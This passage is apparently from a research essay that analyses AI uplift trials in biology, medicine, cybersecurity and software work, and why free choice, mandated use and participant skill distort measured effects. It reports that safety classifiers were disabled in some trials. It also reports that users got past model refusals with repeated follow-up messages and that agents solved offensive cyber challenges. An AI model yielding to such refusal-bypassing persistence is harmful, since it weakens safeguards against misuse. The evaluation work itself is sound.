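There are two main explanations for the small effect. The models of mid-2025 may have been of little use to a novice in the lab, or these participants may have gotten less help from them than they could have.

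Participants' conversations with the models offer some support for the first explanation. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the same article Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Soviet and American cold-war weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

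Other evidence favours the second explanation. Many participants never tried sending the models a picture, some barely used the models, and the training was general and lasted only four hours. Hong and colleagues think that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants gained from the training or from practice during the study. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this comparison is inconclusive because people who are stuck may also prompt more.

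Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Their analysis, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, focuses on one decision in the DNA task that needed no manual skill, namely which of the supplied pieces to join and by what method. In the original trial data, 56 people in the AI group were recorded as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so bench work looked like the main obstacle.

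The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had the wrong combination and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original coding.

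The 41% rate may overstate how easy the bench work was, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But if all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and had finished at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would have raised the AI group's success rate on this task from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. Errors in a purely intellectual step could therefore have hidden a large effect.

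This seems to support the "weak models" explanation, but the two explanations are hard to separate because Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do. A skilled user might have got the right answer from a model that misled a novice, in which case the model's weakness and the novice's inexperience both contributed to the failure. Newer models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and they require less skill from the user. That alone could produce a larger effect if the trial were repeated with the same free choice and equally inexperienced people.

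The forecasters did not expect a quick change. After learning the 2025 result, their median forecast for the AI group's success on the core sequence was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They forecast this before the reanalysis appeared. If bad advice mattered as much as the reanalysis suggests, 7% may well be too low.

### How far to trust the result as a guide to risk

The trial changed some forecasters' estimates of the danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and the other 30 left it unchanged. According to Parry and colleagues, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Whether these changes were justified depends partly on how closely the trial participants' use of AI matches that of the people who pose the risk.

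Hong and colleagues warn that, in biosecurity, their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", meaning the most harm that the leading models could help someone do. They expect novices to get better at using AI as they become familiar with it, and note that other developers can build easier interfaces and specialised tools on top of a model. They say their study may have underestimated what more proficient novices could achieve.

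Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, discusses the same problem in a commentary for METR, which evaluates AI models. He writes that it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects on biology. A trial measures the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and many participants may be slow to learn. He gives the lack of image uploads as an example, but adds that more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

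The trial may have underestimated how much AI would help a real novice with a grievance, who could spend longer than eight weeks learning to use a model and could wait for a better one. It may also have made AI look more useful than it would be outside the trial. Participants had free access to several leading models with the safety classifiers off, and they received training beforehand. They also had an equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, so they could act on good advice immediately. Someone working alone might get equally good advice but be unable to follow it. The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and AI could help more or less with those tasks than with the ones included.

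Righetti still considers the result very informative. Experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and the trial now provides a baseline. He proposes running similar trials perhaps twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that companies run for each new model. This trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would have cost little. He thinks the constraint is a shortage of people who can run such trials. He wants them to work out, among other things, how to get novices to learn to use new models well and how to search hundreds of pages of conversation for bad advice.

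### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller experiment had already given researchers a reason to watch how people use AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, they had to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. Each person had two attempts.

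The researchers encouraged the AI group to use the model's "deep research" mode, in which it searches for sources and writes a long answer. When volunteers in either group got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include help writing another prompt. This kept volunteers progressing so the researchers could observe them at every stage, but the comparison therefore does not show what they would have achieved on their own.

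On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all the steps, against one of the five without. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. With groups this small, even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence. If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

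In preliminary work, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and speak, expecting untrained people to prefer spoken and visual instructions. Most found it distracting and used text instead. Some disliked the voice or the frequent interruptions, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. The model's instructions also repeatedly mentioned pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which confused volunteers considerably. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but volunteers then complained that its long, overly detailed answers slowed them down.

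A table of passes and failures would show none of this. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that records of how people use the AI should be a "co-equal outcome" alongside the quantitative results. Their first reason is that people vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation that researchers can learn little from a single average about how AI helps or hinders. Their second is that knowing where AI helps can suggest where to intervene. For example, a developer might stop a model from giving instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

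Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. This claim is too strong. Watching five people use a model cannot show that they did better because of it, and a developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs to estimate how much difference the model makes. Variation between people is a reason for larger randomised groups, and Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves prefer larger studies where possible.

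The Los Alamos paper's case for detailed records is much better, and the reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports it. The original coding of the DNA task credited 23 people with a correct choice that they did not carry out at the bench. Researchers could not have discovered this from the success rates. They needed time to read the notebooks and conversations that the trial had kept. But the Los Alamos paper gives no figures for how much each volunteer used the model, so its account of use is anecdotal.

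Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a rule for sample size based on persistence. They would make the AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would stop using the model after a recent failure. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group should have about 100 people. The rule is rough, and they don't claim otherwise. With 100 people, a kind of success that happens 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. But the rule does account for the fact that users who keep going after a bad answer may reach outcomes that a small trial would miss, and that participants with free use of AI in a short study can easily give up early.

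### Wet-lab work after the 2025 trial

Other groups have begun their own laboratory trials. In November, the AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which states that the company's wet-lab trials for more capable models are in their early stages. It also describes a small study in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper, using either a pre-release version of Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. One Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's combined score. Because the results depended so heavily on one person, the comparison is weak evidence about the typical user of either model, and Reflection notes that it was not statistically significant.

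Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Torres told the Hindustan Times that the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. He also said the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or "AI power users" who know how to get the most from a model. Giving participants free access won't by itself separate the effects of those two kinds of skill. A second trial of novices could find a larger effect because the models have improved or because ordinary people have had another year of practice with them. Only a record of what participants asked, and what they did with the answers, would help researchers tell which.

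## When people use the model but get less than it can give

In the Active Site trial, nearly everyone with access to a model used one, but the measured effect was still small. Take-up measures only whether people used the model. To benefit from it, they also have to describe the problem well enough for the model to solve it, tell a good answer from a bad one, and act on the good one. Someone who fails at any of these steps still counts as a user, and their poor result is included in the measured effect of use.

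As that trial showed, dividing by take-up doesn't correct for this. Requiring use pushes take-up towards 100%, but how participants use the model is still up to them.

### Compulsory use in a medical trial

The clearest example is a trial led from the University of Oxford, which Bean, Payne and colleagues describe in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026). In the trial, 1,298 UK adults worked through short medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

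Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants with a model had to consult it at least once per scenario, so use was mandated, but the minimum was low.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

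A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, all well below what the models achieved when given the full text. Much of this shortfall began with users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. One user, whose case to diagnose was gallstones, left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

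The rest of the loss came after the model had given a useful answer. Subtracting 34.5% from the lowest of those three rates leaves 31%, so in at least three cases out of ten, a relevant condition appeared in the conversation and the participant still failed to name one. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions.

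The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants. The models received the scenario as the doctors had written it, with every relevant detail, which nobody who falls ill at home would have. An answer also counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They earned £2.25 for thinking about somebody else's illness, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. But the control group had the same pay and scoring and did better at naming conditions, so these objections can't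 explain why the models failed to help.

The researchers tried replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which suggests that some information gets lost in any conversation, even one without a human. However, the simulated patients and the real participants did well in different scenarios, so a developer couldn't use such a simulation to work out how much its real users lose.

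Bean and colleagues correctly interpret their result as the effect of *instructing* people to use a model. A few participants did not follow the instruction closely, and some of the control group relied on AI to some degree. No group could choose freely between the model and a search engine, so we can't tell from the trial whether people would have done better by choosing for themselves. In this trial, though, requiring people to use a capable model left them slightly worse off on one measure and no better off on the other.

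### Novices who scored below their own models

The medical trial used models from 2024 and a quick task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study in which people had better models and much more time. The study was a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. In it, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, all on a computer ("in silico"), with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers encouraged people in the AI condition to use the models, which included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

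Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

Even so, the best model working alone beat the assisted novices on most of the tests where a comparison was possible.

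| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 11% (average), 21% (best) |

On the molecular biology test, a novice who copied the best model's answers verbatim would have scored about twice as high as the assisted novices did.

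In the AI condition, 93.5% of people used the models for research and 80.5% asked them directly for answers, so lack of use doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what a model had told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. (These percentages imply a base of about 77, more than the number of people in the study, so they probably count some people more than once.) Greater deference to the models was correlated with better scores, but it may not have caused them, and the correlation depends on the models being right. In the Oxford trial, where two-thirds of the suggested conditions were wrong, deferring to every suggestion would have been a poor strategy.

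Novices also didn't know which model would turn out to be the best. A novice with two conflicting replies had to choose between them before the answers were marked, while the researchers could pick the top-scoring model afterwards. Some of the gap between novices and the best model therefore comes from choosing the model after seeing the scores.

Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, where people added something the models lacked, but the evidence for this is weak. Some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, after only 18 questions.

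Novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, for example by 28% to 22% on virology troubleshooting. This comparison also needs care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The design is weaker than the interval around the headline figure suggests. Forty-seven participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one condition, usually for a single coding task. The other ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects like English and psychology, answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. Each of these ten alternated between working with and without models, with no randomisation.

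Alternating controls for differences in ability, because it compares each person with herself. But what she learns from a model on Monday can help her without one on Tuesday, which would make the measured effect too small. A larger worry is that so much depends on ten people. Some of the 57 had already worked in testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have been better at using AI than ordinary novices. If so, ordinary novices would fall even further behind the models.

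Scores in the AI condition kept rising through the session on most of the tests, while scores in the internet-only condition barely changed. A study that stopped everyone after 30 minutes would have found less uplift from the same models and people.

### Underuse and overuse

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, includes an appendix based on interviews with several people who run uplift studies. Many of them had seen participants use AI less than the researchers expected. Some had seen participants rely on it so heavily that they forgot they could also search the internet.

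The interviewees attributed much of the variation to how proficient participants were with AI tools. Some people don't know that they can send a model a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong, or that a more careful prompt gets a better reply. People also use a tool more when it is easy and pleasant to use. Access to several models can help because participants can use one to check another's work, but the Scale AI study suggests that novices often don't know what to do when the models disagree. Most interviewees thought that a study of a model's maximum capability needs participants who are trained in AI or already familiar with it.

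To judge whether people are using a model too little, it is better to compare their scores with what the model scores by itself than with what the researchers expected. Researchers may expect too much, and a participant who gives up on a bad model is using it the right amount. If the model by itself outscores the people using it, as on the molecular biology test, they would probably do better by accepting more of its answers. People who outscore the model while using it are contributing something, and a rule that made them follow the model would lose that contribution.

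A mandate applies in the same way to each of these cases. It might get someone who underuses the model to send more prompts without making her believe the replies. It makes things worse for someone who overuses the model, because it gives her an official reason to neglect the search engine.

### RAND's cyber trial and the retest

In biology, researchers usually test a model alone on questions and then test people on a longer task. The comparison is closer in two RAND reports, where people and an AI agent attempted the same computer-security challenges. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person.

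*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with people. RAND ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. The participants attempted three "attack chains", each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete simulated attack.

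Most effects on chain completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. If about half the participants were novices, each novice group had around 40 people. The margin of error on a difference in completion rates would then be roughly 20 points either way, so a real effect of 18 points could miss significance.

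Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every stage. In the Active Site laboratory, the AI group also had its clearest advantage early on.

RAND's summary of the trial describes the AI half as "granted access to AI tools", which could mean either optional or encouraged use, and doesn't report how many people used the tools. Half of the people with access had a model refuse to answer them, so at least half used one. If that also holds among the novices, and if access did nothing for people who didn't use the models, the effect on novices who used them was at most 36 points on the easiest chain. Non-use could therefore have hidden part of the effect on that chain, but it can't explain the results on the harder chains,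 where nearly all the people who used AI failed too.

Refusals are another reason users may get less than a model can give. Of the people who met one, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, or a fifth of the whole AI group. In the Scale AI study, only about one in ten showed any sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards. The two figures measure different things, since a person can get past a refusal without thinking it worth mentioning.

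RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, June 2026). Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than US$20. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

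In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which slightly complicates the result. The overall finding is still that an agent quickly did what people with chatbots almost never managed.

### Newer models or no human in the way

Between the trial and the retest, RAND both switched to newer models and had them operate the computer directly instead of through a human.

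| | Person with a chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models of mid-2025 | Harder chains almost never completed | No result reported |
| Models of early 2026 | No result reported | Every challenge solved |

With only two of the four cells filled, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each cause. If the older models had solved the challenges as agents, the participants would have been the obstacle, and the trial would have badly understated what the AI of 2025 could do. If the older models had failed as agents too, the trial's result would have been about right for its time. Running the older models as agents would be much cheaper than recruiting another 157 people, and would help us more in interpreting the original result.

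Other evidence shows that each cause can have a large effect on its own. The Oxford trial tested the same models with and without a human user, and the success rate at naming medical conditions was about 60 percentage points lower with a human user.

The best evidence for the effect of newer models is AISI's test of December 2026, in which no human took part. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had agents attack a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

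The two causes also interact. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial found that newer models cope better with badly written prompts. Replacing the chatbot with an agent removes the need for many prompts.

### One decision in place of many

Someone working through a long task with a chatbot has to decide at every step whether to ask, what to mention, which reply to believe and how to carry it out. Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model is right on each one 98% of the time, and when it is right, the user gets the answer and follows it correctly 90% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, the model alone would finish it 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of ten) and the user with the model only 28%. Real users can notice mistakes and go back, so the true gap is usually smaller, but it still grows with the length of the task.

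When an agent does the whole task, the main decision left is whether to start it, though someone also has to install it, state the goal and restart it if it hangs. Sperisen and colleagues think some non-technical people would find installing and running Claude Code daunting, although a chatbot can help them with that too.

The result of an uplift study with agents would therefore depend less on skill and more on take-up. In the earlier example, take-up was 60% when use was optional. The effect was 12 points with optional use and 20 with mandated use, assuming non-users would gain as much as users. If an agent replaced the chatbot and succeeded 95% of the time for anyone who started it, compared with 10% for people working unaided, using it would add 85 points. The effect would then be 0.6 × 85 = 51 points with optional use and 85 with mandated use, so the gap between them would grow from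 8 points to 34.

The better the agent, the more a study's result depends on whether people had to use it. Training participants in prompting would matter less, because they would have few prompts to get wrong. The agent's score when working alone would also be close to the result for mandated use, so a study with human participants might add little beyond measuring how many of them choose to use the agent.

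That holds only if the test covers the whole task. In AISI's exercise, somebody had already chosen the target and stated the goal, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. AISI noted that an attacker would still have to get in and avoid or outpace the people watching for intruders. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A person may still have plenty to do before and after the part the agent handles.

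### Whether the model's own score is a ceiling

The score a model gets working alone is a rough guide to the best a novice could do with it, since novices mostly have little to add. How far a novice falls below that score roughly shows how much is lost through poor use. The score isn't a true maximum, partly because people can contribute. AISI noted that a human steering the agent might have improved its results, and an expert would probably contribute more than the novices in the Scale AI study did.

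The model's score also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the multiple-choice questions with no worked examples, while people could question several models for up to an hour and a half. Better elicitation might therefore have raised the models' scores further. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. It found that agents kept doing better as they got more computing time, with no sign of levelling off. A user can buy more computing time without knowing anything about security. AISI describes its December results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

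The model's score can also be too high a standard. The Oxford scenarios gave the models information that a real user might never have typed, and no one could tell which model was best in the Scale AI study until afterwards. A study that reports the model's score beside its human results should therefore state what information the model got, how much computing time it had, and whether the score is for the best model or the average one.

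### From the screen to the bench

A good objection to using these scores to judge biological risk is that a model can answer every question about a protocol correctly without giving its user the skill to carry it out. In a computer-security exercise the agent can carry out the attack itself, so its score measures the finished job, but in biology the model produces text and somebody still has to grow the cells. Romero-Severson and colleagues count the skill needed to carry out complex protocols among the main barriers that keep novices from making biological weapons.

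The Scale AI study tested people on a screen, and Scale Labs acknowledges in its summary that they would still have to turn the knowledge into action in the real world. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed went further and considered tasks done purely on paper or screen "highly dubious" as stand-ins for realistic threats. The evidence fits their view, since uplift was large on a screen but very small in the Active Site laboratory, with models from the same few months.

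But the objection applies only to manual work. Laboratory tasks also include decisions that a model could make alone, and the reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that correct advice on one such decision could have roughly doubled the number of people who finished the DNA task. Even then, most people who attempted the task would have failed, however well the model scored on planning.

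## When choice makes AI look more useful than it is

Underuse and clumsy use both make a model look weaker than it is. Free choice can also make it look stronger than it is, most simply when people choose not to use it on tasks where it would have misled them.

### Leaving the model alone when it is wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without AI.

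The researchers also set one business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. According to *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), an online summary of the study, 84.5% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two GPT-4 groups. The average success rate with GPT-4 was about 19 percentage points lower, a figure also given in MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*.

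GPT-4 is out of date, and a current model might well solve that problem. But every model still gets some tasks wrong, and the value of being free to ignore the model depends on how well people can spot those tasks. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, and the model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points on six and lowers it by 20 on the other four.

| How people use the model | Average effect over the ten tasks |
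|---|---|
| On every task, as a mandate would require | +4 points |
| Only on the six tasks where it helps | +12 points |
| On five tasks picked at random | +2 points |
| Only on the four tasks where it does harm | −8 points |

The first two rows differ by 8 points because people who choose perfectly avoid a 20-point loss on 40% of the tasks. This is the same identity that links optional and mandated effects, applied to tasks instead of people.

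The 12-point result correctly measures the effect of access to the model, but it overstates the benefit to expect if an employer requires the model for everything, or if an agent does the whole job and nobody decides task by task whether to trust it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on GPT-4 too much and could not easily tell which tasks were beyond it, even though the work was familiar. The "jagged frontier" of the title refers to the fact that the model may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a person. Novices are probably even less likely to avoid the right tasks, so skilful avoidance is more likely to raise the measured effect in trials with experts.

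### Teams that brought their own agents

Some studies let people choose whether to have AI, then compare those who chose it with those who didn't. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 report from the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, makes this comparison using a three-day contest from November 2025. In the contest, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 security challenges. Among these, 87 AI teams (72.5%, although the report gives 73.3%) and 441 human-only teams (46%) solved at least one.

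The report calls this a "controlled comparison", but it mentions no random assignment. Teams apparently decided for themselves whether to enter with an agent. Doing so meant connecting it to the contest through a technical interface, which takes some skill and suggests some ambition. The human-only side may have included more people who were just having a go. In general:

gap between users and non-users = effect of AI on the users + gap there would have been without AI

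The contest measured only the left-hand side, which was 26.5 points, so its results are compatible with all three of the following cases. If the AI teams would have had a 60% success rate without their agents, the agents added 12.5 points. If the teams would have reached 72.5% anyway, the agents added nothing. If they were weaker than the other teams and would have reached only 35%, the agents added 37.5 points.

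The way Hack The Box averaged its results can also inflate the report's headline figure, that AI teams had a 3.2 times higher solve rate. The company calculated the ratio of AI teams' solve rate to human-only teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. A challenge that very few human-only teams solved can produce a huge ratio and pull up the average. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

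The advantage also shrank among the best teams, to 1.69 times in the top 5%, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Comparing teams within each rank doesn't control for skill, because a team's rank depends partly on what its AI did, so two teams with the same rank may have very different abilities. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, but we can't conclude much from this for the same reason. The agents may have slowed them down, or slower teams may have been keener to bring an agent.

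### When the people who choose AI were likelier to fail

Shin, Kim and Shin, in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, found evidence that people who chose to use AI were less able than those who did not, so a simple comparison would understate its benefit. They studied complaints about financial companies that US consumers had sent to a government agency, and used detection software to identify those probably written with AI. By March 2024, these made up 9.8% of complaints.

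Companies offered relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3% of the cases that were probably written with AI and 39.9% of those that probably were not, a raw gap of 9.4 percentage points. To estimate how much of the gap AI caused, the researchers used two features of each consumer's postal area that predict AI use: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Using these in place of random assignment, they estimated an effect of 6.9 points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

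So the raw gap was too large, as the usual assumption predicts. But when Shin and colleagues compared complaints about the same type of issue and adjusted for changes over time, the gap was too small. Converting their results to odds ratios makes the pattern easier to see.

| Comparison | Odds of relief with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Raw | 1.46 |
| Adjusted for time and type of issue | 1.22 |
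| Estimated effect of AI | 1.40 |

One explanation is that people who used AI tended to have the types of complaint that companies settle more often, but were less likely than others with similar complaints to get relief without AI. This makes sense if the people who look for help are those who struggle to write a persuasive letter in English. The models behind the last two rows also differ in their other controls, so selection may not explain the whole difference between those rows. However, the study's direct test for selection found that people with a lower underlying chance of relief were more likely to use AI.

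These estimates depend on the exclusion restriction, which requires that the postal-area measures affect relief only through AI use. The researchers checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release and found no significant link between the measures and relief. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. They also ran experiments in which people acting as complaint handlers rated the same complaints with and without ChatGPT's edits. In the first experiment, the edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the likelihood of compensation. This result supports the claim that AI helped, but it doesn't show who chose to use it.

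In an uplift study, selection could bias the estimate in either direction. Confident participants may use the model because they know how to get good work from it, while struggling participants may turn to it after trying everything else. Adjusting for only some of the differences between users and non-users can even make the estimate worse, if the bias from those differences was partly cancelling out the bias from the rest.

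### From willing users to everyone

Even a correct estimate for willing users overstates the effect when it is applied to everyone. In the earlier example, quoting the users' 20-point gain as the effect of access would overstate that effect by 8 points.

The error can be much larger when people use a tool for only a small part of their work. Lobentanzer describes a study of an AI scribe among 332 doctors. Over eight weeks, the share of doctors using it rose from 15% to 50%, but the share of notes it wrote rose only from 5% to 15%. Multiplying the time saved per AI-written note by the total number of notes would overstate the clinic's saving almost sevenfold. Requiring doctors to use the scribe for every note might not produce that larger saving, because another study in the same review found that the time savings went mostly to doctors who had been slow at writing notes, and efficient doctors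 gained very little.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code, with each item taking an hour. AI doubles the speed of coding but doesn't speed up the documents. The old day's work, four documents and four pieces of code, now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight pieces of code. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on the new day's work is 50%.

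The gain in value lies between the two. It is 41% if documents and code are worth most in combination, so that value is the square root of the product of their quantities. The three figures move further apart as AI improves. In a second example, where each piece of code used to take five hours and coding becomes five times faster, the gain in value is 124%, and the other two figures are 67% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time it would once have taken would suggest.

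The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, and METR acknowledges that they may not. Still, the example is a good reason to distrust estimates based only on tasks people did with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a "soft upper bound" and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

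Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them can also mislead. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

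### A slowdown that free choice should have prevented

That finding came from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

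The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to finish 24% sooner, and afterwards believed they had finished 20% sooner.

The option to work without AI did little to protect these developers from being slowed down, because they were wrong about when to take it. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who want to work quickly should stop using a tool when they notice it slowing them down, so at worst AI should have no effect on their speed. But these developers didn't notice, and they worked without AI in only 16.4% of the AI-allowed cases with labelled screen recordings. In the table of ten tasks above, they would be closer to the bottom row than to the second.

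The trial itself may have added to the problem. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive, much as other researchers had seen participants neglect the search engine. Becker and colleagues compared developers who reported normal use with those who reported experimenting or using AI as much as possible and found no clear effect, but with 16 people they could easily have missed one.

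### Tasks that never reached the coin toss

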